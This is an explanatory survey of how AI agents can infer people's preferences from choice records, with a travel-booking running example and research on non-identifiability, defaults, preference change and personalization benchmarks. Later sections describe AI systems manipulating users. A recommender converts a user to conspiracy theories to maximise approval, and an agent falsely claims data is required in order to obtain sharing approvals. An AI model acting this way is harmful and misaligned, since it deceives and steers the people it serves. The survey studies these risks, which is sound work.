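- People give up some reward to keep their behaviour varied, which steers them away from plans that one slip would ruin. Someone like this might take a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections that are easy to miss.

### One record, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can learn about a person's preferences from their behaviour without assuming a behavioural model. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, the decision procedure that turns those wants into actions, with all its biases and mistakes. Any pair of planner and reward function that produces the person's behaviour is a possible explanation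 of it.

The traveller paid $40 and then $80 extra for a direct flight but refused to pay $200. The table gives three explanations for these choices. The numbers show how much better the direct flight is than the connecting one, in dollars, under each reward function.

| Extra cost | Choice | Rational | Anti-rational | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Direct | +80 | −80 | 0 |
| $80 | Direct | +40 | −40 | 0 |
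| $200 | Connecting | −80 | +80 | 0 |

The rational traveller values a direct flight at $120 and picks whichever option scores higher. The anti-rational traveller dislikes direct flights, enjoys spending money, and always picks the option that scores lower. The indifferent traveller has no preferences and follows a fixed rule of flying direct if it costs less than $120 extra. All three would also fly direct at $100 and connect at $150, so we could not tell them apart by observing more bookings like these.

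The general proof is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. The traveller's bookings are therefore consistent with any preference, even one for as many layovers as possible. A longer record would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

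Nobody seriously believes that the traveller is anti-rational, but the same ambiguity can arise between two sensible explanations. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may be trying to win money and judging Bob's hand by the odds, or trying to flatter Bob by letting him win and judging his hand by his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites, but each is paired with a reasonable way of estimating who will win.

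### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the same facts, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour are enough to generate it, so no explanation can be much simpler than a bare description of the behaviour.
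2. A few lines of code turn that description into an explanation. One way is to give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, then add a planner that picks the highest reward. Another is to use the description itself as the planner and set every reward to zero.
3. These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code. So the correct explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

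The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, which is true of ordinary ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the correct explanation is *more* complicated than the empty ones. It would have to specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, so we can't identify the mistakes from a description of behaviour alone. Even if this argument is wrong, the fourth step implies that we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

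### What unlimited data cannot show

Even if the observer knows the correct behavioural model, some differences between reward functions stay hidden, however much behaviour the observer sees. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which ones. For the logit model and the model of people who keep their behaviour varied, two kinds of difference stay hidden.

The first is *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for reaching a situation and takes it back when the person leaves. If an action *a* leads from situation *s* to situation *s*′, the new reward is

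*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here Φ gives each situation any number we like, and *γ* is the *discount factor*, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. Suppose *γ* is 0.9, and Φ is 50 for Singapore and zero everywhere else. Arriving in Singapore then adds 45 points. Leaving one step later subtracts 50 points, which discounts to 45 at the time of arrival, so the two cancel. We therefore can't tell from the traveller's routes whether they enjoy reaching Singapore and hate leaving it, or don't care about Singapore at all.

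The second kind moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose a traveller has only ever booked connections with a 10 per cent risk of missing the second flight.

| | Catches the flight | Misses it | Average at 10% risk | Average at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes missing flights | 0 | −100 | −10 | −50 |
| Enjoys missing flights | −20 | +80 | −10 | +30 |

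Both reward functions imply the same bookings when the risk is 10 per cent. In a snowstorm that raises the risk to 50 per cent, one traveller would avoid the connection and the other would seek it out.

If people always take the best action, even more stays hidden, because their behaviour doesn't show how they would rank the alternatives.

These ambiguities are harmless as long as conditions stay the same. Under the logit model, for example, all reward functions that fit the behaviour give the same ranking of possible ways of behaving. This agreement is no longer guaranteed once the probabilities of outcomes change, even slightly. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they give the same ranking, to 1, the maximum. After any change in the probabilities, reward functions that fitted the same behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart.

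This worst case can involve absurd numbers. A reward of −1,000,000 for catching the flight and 8,999,900 for missing it also averages −10 at a 10 per cent risk. At 11 per cent, the average rises to almost 100,000. An agent can reasonably rule out such rewards in advance, even though they are consistent with the record.

A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. If *γ* falls to 0.8 and the Singapore rewards stay as they were, arriving still adds 45 points but leaving subtracts only 40. An agent using this reward function would send the traveller through Singapore for no reason.

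### How accurate must the behavioural model be?

Real people don't fit any of the three models exactly. Skalse and Abate prove how far someone can depart from each model before the inferred reward gives wrong answers.

| Assumed model | Departures that still reveal the best behaviour | Departures that still reveal the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | None | None; the full ranking is generally hidden anyway |
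| Logit | Any, if every action has some chance and the best one is always the most likely | Only a different sensitivity |
| Keeps behaviour varied | No simple description | Only a different taste for variety |

As the middle row shows, the logit model can identify a person's best course of action whatever the pattern of their mistakes, provided that they choose the best action most often in each situation. Getting the sensitivity wrong is also harmless here, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. A systematic bias is more serious, because it can make a worse option the one the person chooses most often.

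The logit model is much more sensitive to errors about time and risk. If the observer's discount factor differs even slightly from the person's, Skalse and Abate can't guarantee an error below 0.5 on their scale, a level at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about the probabilities the person was acting on. For example, an agent may assume the traveller knew that the risk of missing a flight was 10 per cent when the traveller thought it was 2 per cent.

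Skalse and Abate also show that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This result is less alarming, because their proof relies on people who barely care what happens. If someone is almost indifferent between two airlines, a few chance bookings can reverse the preference an agent infers.

These errors don't show in a method's output. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong behavioural model still yields a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own.

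### Predicting choices without knowing preferences

Checking a proposed action only requires predicting what the principal would choose. If the agent proposes booking a direct flight for $100 extra, the rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations all predict that the traveller would choose it, so the agent can get the right answer even if it picks the wrong explanation.

A reward function can simply be a copy of the behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always use the logarithm of each action's probability as that action's reward. Suppose the traveller leaves for the airport three hours early on 80 per cent of trips and later on the rest. The rewards are then log 0.8 = −0.22 for leaving early and log 0.2 = −1.61 for leaving later, and the logit formula turns them back into 80 and 20 per cent. These rewards fit the behaviour perfectly but don't explain why the traveller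 leaves early.

The reason for a choice matters when conditions change. Suppose a reliable train replaces an unreliable bus. A traveller who left early for fear of missing the flight would now leave later, but the copied reward assigns value to leaving early in itself, so it still predicts an early departure 80 per cent of the time.

Economists face the same problem when they forecast the effects of a new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past behaviour gave no direct evidence of what people would do under a much lower one. Researchers instead estimated people's preferences about cars and simulated their choices under other tax rates. The resulting forecast depends on the behavioural model being right.

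Even knowing someone's goals may not be enough to predict their choices, because their beliefs can be hidden too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for AI agents. In one example, a medical AI knows exactly how well two treatments work for its current patients. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a particular level. These patients may respond differently from people who have that blood pressure naturally, and the AI's past behaviour doesn't show what it believes about them. Under one set of beliefs that fits all the data, the first treatment would succeed 20 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. Under another, the figures are 80 and 40 per cent, so the AI would make the opposite choice.

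Correcting a person's mistakes is harder still, because here the three explanations of the traveller's bookings call for different actions. To make the traveller better off, an agent would book the direct flight at $100 if the traveller is rational and the connecting one if the traveller is anti-rational. If the traveller is indifferent, either flight would do. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

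### Ways to narrow the possibilities

People infer one another's preferences all the time, and they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable decision, which observation alone can't supply. An agent could be built to assume, for instance, that people seldom choose the opposite of what they want. This would rule out the anti-rational traveller, but it wouldn't settle whether someone who always books the 6 a.m. flight likes early mornings or keeps forgetting that they hate them.

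Economists often make a more technical assumption that fixes the reward of one action in every situation, such as setting the reward for staying at home to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains how this kind of assumption selects a single reward function from all those that fit. But Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict behaviour in new conditions.

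Another approach is to collect more varied evidence. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their rewards up to a constant. Suppose the traveller's bookings show that a connection is worth −10 to them at a 10 per cent risk of missing the flight and −30 at a 30 per cent risk. Only rewards of 0 for catching the flight and −100 for missing it fit both figures. This inference holds only if the traveller knows the risks, follows the assumed behavioural model and feels the same about a missed flight on both trips.

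An agent can also combine choices with what people say, which Skalse and Abate suggest may help. If the traveller says they hate layovers, the anti-rational explanation looks even less likely. But answering a question is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because a traveller who likes layovers but says the opposite of what they want would give the same answer. The agent has to assume that people usually know their preferences and report them truthfully, which is plausible for layovers but less so for a honeymoon.

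Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data, which is easiest when the reward is already known. In a study of professional tennis players described by Rawat and Rust, researchers assumed that each server wanted only to win the game, so they could infer what servers believed about their chances with different serves. An agent could similarly study someone's mistakes in tasks with a clear goal and allow for them elsewhere, but it would have to assume that the person makes the same mistakes when, for example, booking a holiday. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 attempt to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties. A more encouraging 2021 study found that more accurate behavioural models led to smaller errors in the inferred reward.

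The most cautious approach is to draw only the conclusions on which all the compatible explanations agree, which extends the survivor test to new conditions. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if at least one option would be a mistake under every set of beliefs that fits its behaviour, and *strongly predictable* if all but one would be. They prove exactly when an option can be ruled out. Ruling one out is generally easier if the new condition was already common in the data. In the medical example, neither treatment can be ruled out. The method assumes that the agent understands the effects of its actions in familiar conditions and always chooses what it believes is best.

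Rawat and Rust cite similar results for rewards, where some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits. How many conclusions hold under every explanation that fits depends on which explanations the observer considers. If the observer allows every possible planner and reward, the explanations that fit all predict the same choices, but no conclusion about what the person wants holds under all of them.

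## Which features of a choice record mislead?

A choice record is more likely to mislead because of ordinary shopping behaviour than because the traveller is anti-rational. People miss options, misread fares, leave pre-ticked boxes unchanged and let their children use the account. Each of these can produce an accurate entry that supports a false conclusion. A developer can detect most such errors, but usually only with information that a list of bookings doesn't contain.

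### Options the person never saw

Suppose the traveller's only recorded booking is a direct flight that cost $200 extra. The earlier calculation used three possible values for flying direct ($60, $120 and $240), each with a starting probability of one third. If the traveller saw a connecting flight and turned it down, this booking raises the probability of the $240 value to 89 per cent. But if the connecting flight was on a second page of results that they never opened, they had only one flight to choose from and would have booked it whichever of the three values was correct, so the probability should stay at one third.

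A limited budget can also remove options. A traveller with $1,400 left on their card will take the $1,300 flight with the long layover over the $1,700 one, however much they hate waiting.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

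In the simulations, a person chose a route across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot inferred from that choice how much the person disliked lava and long routes. The table shows the average *regret*, the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong menu. A negative figure means the error happened to help.

| Robot's error about the menu | Could the person have chosen the best option? | Average regret |
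|---|---|---|
| Left out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added options the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the errors often made no difference to what the robot did. The last average is high because of a few cases with very high regret, in which the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. Suppose the only flights with seats left have layovers of 19 and 25 hours, and the traveller takes the 19-hour one. An agent that doesn't know about the 25-hour layover, and assumes that 2-hour and 5-hour layovers were also on sale, will think the traveller picked the longest wait available.

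Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large menu, which makes this worst case less likely, and checking that menu with the person. But the robot in the peanut example had already assumed too large a menu. A log of the options the website displayed, their order, and the traveller's spending limit at the time would address the cause more directly. Search engines offer a precedent. According to *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023), people tend to click on results near the top of the page even when lower ones are better. Researchers measured this tendency with eye-tracking, which led to ranking algorithms that allow for it.

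### Choices made on false beliefs

A traveller with one suitcase buys a $400 ticket instead of a $450 ticket on another airline, believing that both include a checked bag. Only the $450 ticket does, and the first airline charges $90 for one at the airport. The traveller thought they were saving $50 but paid $40 more. An agent given the full prices will infer that the traveller likes the first airline enough to pay $40 extra for it.

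*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives a starker example. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't mean they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a choice as a mistake if the person misperceived their options and chooses differently when conditions are clearer. They would accept evidence other than choices, such as the person saying that they misunderstood something, or a simple test showing that they didn't know a crucial fact.

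A complaint or cancellation soon after purchase would be a warning sign for a booking agent. A saved copy of the booking page would show whether the page mentioned the baggage charge. The agent could also ask the traveller what they thought the fare included.

Even after finding a mistake, the agent has to decide what to predict. The traveller might well repeat the mistake if left alone, so a predictor trained on their bookings could correctly predict it. But if the agent mentions the charge before buying, the traveller will probably give a different answer.

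### When the menu changes the choice

The survivor test treats a reversal as a contradiction, but some reversals are sensible. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone at dinner takes an apple when there are two in the basket, but leaves the last one out of politeness. Adding a second apple to the menu reverses their choice between an apple and nothing, which violates the weak axiom even though their tastes haven't changed.

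Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that judging whether choices are consistent requires referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura agree but show how to keep a consistency test. They list the options that a norm forbids on each menu and compare the chosen option only with the rest. If a norm forbids taking the last apple, leaving it is then not evidence of how much the person likes apples, and it doesn't contradict taking an apple when there are several.

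The traveller might have a rule against booking the most expensive fare on their employer's account. Offered fares of $900 and $1,200, they take the cheaper one. When a $2,000 fare is also on sale, they take the $1,200 one. An agent that knows the rule can see that the first booking was no evidence against the $1,200 fare. It needs to get the rule from the traveller or the employer, because the method lets almost anything count as a norm. An agent free to invent norms could make any record look consistent by treating everything the traveller didn't choose as forbidden.

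In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine, because the extra option reveals something about the host. A guest might likewise avoid a hotel that also rents rooms by the hour. No norm forbids the tea, so the agent's description of the outcomes has to distinguish tea in a house where people use cocaine from tea in a house where they presumably don't.

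To detect either kind of reversal, the agent needs the whole menu for each past choice, including options that seemed irrelevant.

### Habit and weak self-control

Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a smart pantry that learns what to order by watching what someone eats. This person can't resist tortilla chips, so they keep only a few small bags at home. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders larger ones. Its predictions about eating are correct, but the person ends up eating far more chips than they want to.

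An *inversion problem* arises when the goal involves a mental state, such as a considered preference, that the data don't measure directly and that must be inferred from behaviour. For example, a longer record of what a person eats would help predict what they will eat next, but it wouldn't show which snacks they regret.

In this example, though, a record of past purchases would have helped. The person had been buying small bags on purpose, and a pantry that compared its orders with those purchases would have kept ordering small bags. An agent should therefore compare a proposed purchase with earlier ones where it can, though this won't help someone who also shops on impulse.

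The best evidence Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite is an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that orders posts by predicted engagement ranked posts lower if they came from friends of another race in the United States, or from Muslim friends of Hindu users in India. This held even after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content. When asked, users valued posts from their own group and the other group about equally. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more deliberately, did not show the same pattern, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argue more generally in *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) that algorithms trained on behaviour fail to reflect users' preferences when psychological biases affect what users do.

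A developer can look for unreliable entries by comparing quick actions with slower ones. If someone often clicks on a kind of article but rarely finishes one, the clicks are probably poor evidence of what they value. A developer can also survey a small group about which purchases they regret and apply the results to similar users. Neither method removes the problem entirely, since slower choices are less prone to habit but not free of it.

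Timestamps would also help identify misleading choices. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift, yet developers who train algorithms on radiologists' diagnoses typically don't record how long the radiologists had been working. An AI travel agent could check whether someone made their extravagant bookings late at night, when they may have been tired.

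### Defaults and shared accounts

Suppose a traveller has bought insurance on nine of twelve trips. On those nine, the website had already ticked the insurance box, and on the other three it hadn't. Based on the purchases alone, there is a 75 per cent chance that the traveller will want insurance next time, but they left the box unchanged on all twelve trips, which suggests that they accept whatever the default is.

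People also approve requests without much scrutiny. In the study of data permissions by Wu and colleagues, 97 per cent of participants agreed at least once to share data that the task didn't need, even though every permission question came with a warning that the assistant might collect too much. When the unneeded item was the name of an online workspace, they agreed 88.9 per cent of the time. Some may not have minded sharing the data, and we can't tell from an approval whether the person didn't mind or wasn't paying attention. An agent could record which option the website had preselected and how long the person took to answer. It could also sometimes ask with nothing preselected and compare the answers.

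In other cases, someone other than the principal made the choice. If one partner always books aisle seats and the other always books window seats, their joint account shows an even split. An agent that treats the account as one person will give each type of seat an approval probability of 50 per cent, which is wrong for both partners.

The passenger named on a booking isn't always the person who chose the flight. A woman who books flights for her elderly father may pay extra for short walks between gates, which wouldn't matter to her or a younger passenger. The agent needs to know who made each booking, who it was for and who paid.

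### Approvals that the agent caused

An agent's mistakes can also enter the record as evidence. Wu and colleagues deliberately included unneeded data in a quarter of their permission questions. When participants believed this data was necessary, they shared it 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 38 per cent when they recognised that it wasn't. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that many users believe an assistant even when it is wrong. The false belief may not have caused all the extra sharing, because people who misjudge what a task needs may also be more willing to share.

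When participants thought the unneeded data was necessary, they chose "always share" in about 30 per cent of their answers, which would let the assistant send the same data again without asking.

Suppose an agent asks for someone's passport number on ten domestic bookings, each time wrongly saying that the airline requires it. The person agrees eight times. The agent estimates an approval probability of 80 per cent, which meets its threshold, so it sends the number on the next ninety bookings without asking. If it counts every booking without a complaint as another approval, it will record 98 approvals out of 100, even though the person answered only ten questions, each after being given a false reason.

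To break this loop, a system should store the person's answers separately from its own actions and record what the agent told the person before each answer. It can also test its requests by occasionally asking without a recommendation. If the approval rate then falls sharply, the earlier approvals were partly a response to the agent's recommendations.

The same problem affects an agent that writes messages for someone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude in *Who's in Charge?* and found people who regretted sending messages it had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". An agent that learned someone's style from their sent mail would copy these messages too.

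Positive feedback wouldn't necessarily filter them out. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Each severe form occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

### When the agent changes what people want

The record in the passport example is wrong about what the person wants, but an agent can also make a record right by changing what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who initially dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time a recommender system shows him one, it loses 100 points because he objects. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure earns 100 points. Over more than two rounds, the system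 therefore scores highest by showing him a conspiracy theory every time.

A system can manipulate Bob without being programmed to if it maximises his approval over time, with each recommendation judged by what he wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to maximising approval in this way.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but if developers first measured his preferences after he had become a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would favour keeping him one. Carroll and colleagues call this effect *reward lock-in*. They compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the best action.

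An agent gains an incentive to influence people when developers train or select it for winning approval. Checking its proposed actions against past decisions doesn't create that incentive by itself. A higher match rate wouldn't reveal such influence, because an agent can raise the rate either by learning what people want or by making them want what it predicts. A developer could look for influence by comparing users with similar people who haven't used the agent. But the comparison would show only that the agent had changed people, and some changes are welcome. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical example can describe desirable influence if the story is different.

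### Counting only choices that don't conflict

Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to use a record without deciding which of someone's conflicting choices reflects their true preference. They describe each decision as a menu of options and an *ancillary condition*, a circumstance that may affect the choice but shouldn't count when judging the options. Examples include the time of the decision, the order of the options and which one is the default. One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the condition.

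Their test for an ancillary condition, which suits agents well, is whether the circumstance would change if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red when another person chooses it, so colour is part of the option. But the description "the box I found already ticked" refers to the person choosing, so it is part of the condition.

Suppose a traveller makes each of these choices twice, with a different option preselected each time:

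| Options | First option preselected | Second option preselected | Unambiguous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime or overnight flight | Daytime | Daytime | Daytime |
| Standard or flexible fare | Standard | Flexible | None |
| Insurance or no insurance | Insurance | No insurance | None |

An ordinary predictor could get all six choices right by learning that the traveller sticks with the default on fares and insurance. But when an agent buys the ticket directly, the traveller sees no screen and no default. Whether they would choose insurance then depends on which screen the agent imagines, and the record doesn't show which screen to imagine.

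The rule never overrules a choice that it counts as evidence, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property can settle more comparisons. It also gives the same answers as ordinary revealed preference when someone's choices are consistent.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule settles fewer questions, in this example one of three, and they concede that it may rule out very little when choices conflict badly. They imagine a shopper who picks strawberry jam over any single alternative but buys nothing when faced with thirty flavours. Under their rule, both strawberry jam and buying nothing remain defensible choices from the thirty. This limitation may matter less than it seems to, because people whose choices reverse more often are harder to predict anyway, as Ellis and Huang found with lotteries.

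An agent also has less information than the theory assumes. The rule avoids cycles only if the agent knows what the person would choose from every finite menu. If the record contains only A over B, B over C and C over A, the rule still produces a cycle. A choice from all three would break the cycle, but the person may never have faced that menu. In a short record, "never chose the overnight flight" may mean the person turned it down only once.

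Excluding choices that someone made while confused or misinformed can allow a verdict in more cases, provided there is evidence that they misunderstood their options. Weak self-control is harder to handle. If someone plans on Monday to skip dessert on Friday and then orders it, the plan might express their real preference, or it might underrate the pleasure of dessert. Asking them in advance which choice should count doesn't settle it, because their answer might underrate that pleasure too.

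### Preferences that don't exist yet

All these remedies assume that the person already has a preference for the agent to find, but many psychologists think that people often form preferences while choosing. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) applies this idea to shopping agents. It divides a product's features according to what a person needs before they can say what they want.

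| Type of feature | Example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question |
| Experience | A style they recognise only on seeing it | Examples |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation |

The type can vary between people, since a tailor may need no explanation of fabrics.

In one study, 25 people were asked to imagine shopping for a sweater and were questioned about ten features. For each feature, they could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions unaided. People stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after reading an explanation. The study was small, and any written preference counted as a success, so some answers may have been guesses that the person would later have changed.

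Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models as shopping agents with simulated customers. Each customer was based on a real person's purchases or ratings and had a hidden target, which was an item of clothing, a film or a book. The agent could talk to the customer for up to five turns before recommending five items. The customer picked one, using only the preferences they had formed during the conversation.

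No model led customers to the right item more than 56 per cent of the time in any of the three categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 per cent when it received every preference at the start, but 27.6 per cent when it had to help the customer form them. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but didn't explain technical features unprompted.

For these customers, GPT-4.1 Mini's average score fell from 36 per cent to 24 per cent when the researchers gave it a record of their past choices. When the researchers instead replaced its descriptions of items with complete ones, the score rose to 46 per cent.

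The benchmark tests whether an agent can help someone discover what they would want if they knew more. Every simulated customer had a fixed target from the start, so the benchmark can't show that people have no existing preference to retrieve. A couple planning a honeymoon may have no such target, and the hotels they see first could shape what they come to want.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, see helping people think as a better use of AI than copying their mistakes or steering everyone towards the same choice. But an agent that helps the couple choose a hotel also influences their choice, and their booking will enter the record as though they had wanted that hotel all along. The agent could check for this influence by starting again a few days later with different hotels. If the couple's taste changes with the examples,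 their first answer was not yet a preference the agent could rely on.

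## What happens when the person has changed?

A preference can be clear when the person acts on it and out of date by the next booking. Suppose the Melbourne traveller took overnight flights on every long trip until last year, but can no longer sleep on planes. The old bookings are still good evidence of what the traveller wanted then, but not of what the traveller wants now.

The checks described so far mostly don't account for changes in the person. The survivor test can find a contradiction between two choices made ten years apart, and the Bayesian calculation gives a refusal from 2019 as much weight as one from last week.

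### Lasting change, temporary need or different context?

Here are three invented travellers who used to take overnight flights (O) and then began to book daytime ones (D).

| Reason for the daytime flights | Eight bookings, oldest first |
|---|---|
| Lasting change: can no longer sleep on planes | O O O D D D D D |
| Temporary need: was recovering from surgery | O O O D D O O O |
| Different context: the children came along | O O O D D O D O |

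After five bookings, the three travellers' records are identical, but the agent should treat each one differently. It should stop relying on the first traveller's overnight bookings. It should set aside the second traveller's two daytime bookings once that traveller has recovered. The third traveller hasn't changed, so every booking is still good evidence, but only about trips with the same companions.

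Later bookings would eventually show which of the three cases applies, but several of those bookings might be wrong. Information about the trip, such as the number of passengers or a message about the operation, could show this immediately.

A memory can also be relevant to a request without applying to it. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes concise writing but needs a detailed team report. The user still likes concise writing, but that preference shouldn't decide how long the report is.

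### How often do preferences change?

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, people described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again in the next survey.

The researchers counted a large change when two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This happened after 17.5 per cent of the 470 events they analysed. With a threshold of one point, the figure was about 70 per cent.

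Some of this movement is probably noise, since people don't use a rating scale in exactly the same way every fortnight. The participants were mostly young, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, the results suggest that an agent shouldn't discard its record after every event in a person's life, because most events left most preferences roughly unchanged.

### Established, uncertain and revised preferences

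*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies what an assistant should do at each stage of a change in a user's preference. It calls a preference *established* if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, *uncertain* if the evidence is ambiguous or only a hint, and *revised* if newer evidence has replaced it.

In one of their examples, a simulated user prefers three-star hotels. When she plans a cricket weekend, the assistant should offer three-star hotels without asking. Later she mentions that she "might push the boat out a bit" for a reunion but hasn't decided, so the assistant should check whether three stars is still right. Her preference then changes to four stars, and a plan that still assumes three-star prices is out of date. The test treats this as a change in her taste, although a real person might want four stars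 for reunions and three for cricket.

The researchers first asked people which replies they preferred. Three annotators judged each of 500 conversations, in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi or Indonesian.

| Preferred reply | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
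| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Acknowledge a change and update | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People agreed strongly on what the assistant should not do once a preference was in doubt, but not on what it should do instead, so Dey and colleagues accepted several kinds of reply. If a preference was uncertain, the assistant could ask, check or offer options. If the person had revised a preference, the assistant could also acknowledge the change.

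They then tested eight language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama 3.1 8B, on 25,006 turns of conversation with 250 simulated users. In one version of the test, the model picked from four replies, two of which were appropriate, and in another it wrote its own.

| Result, averaged over eight models | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked an appropriate reply from the list | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
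| Wrote an appropriate reply | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Wrote a reply that mainly acted on the known preference | 83% | 59% | 52% |

The models picked a good reply from a list 82.4 per cent of the time but wrote one only 36.9 per cent of the time. Part of this gap is due to guessing, because random guesses would get half the list questions right. If the models guessed whenever they couldn't identify the good reply, they identified it about 65 per cent of the time, which is still far above 36.9 per cent.

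The results also depend on how replies are scored, because many replies acted on the old preference and added a question. Dey and colleagues judged each reply by its main approach. When they instead accepted any reply that contained an appropriate element, about half of the replies to uncertain preferences still failed. An agent that is unsure whether a person still wants three-star hotels should ask before it books one.

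### Why better prompts hardly helped

Dey and colleagues tried five ways to fix this without retraining the models. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the share of appropriate replies.

| Remedy | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the five kinds of reply and when to use them | −0.8 | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| State whether each preference is established, uncertain or revised | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
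| Ask the model to reason step by step first | −1.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 |
| Show worked examples | −3.4 | +3.5 | +4.7 |
| Generate five replies and keep the best | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

The remedies that helped most when a preference was doubtful did harm when it was established. They seem to have made the models more cautious in general without making them better at detecting when caution was needed.

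The most surprising result is in the second row, where correct labels made almost no difference. But when the prompt named the kind of reply to write, such as offering options, the models complied 95 per cent of the time. So they could write every kind of reply when instructed to, but they didn't infer from "this preference is uncertain" that they should check it. A developer could write ordinary code to look up the label and put the matching instruction in the prompt, though the label would still have to be correct.

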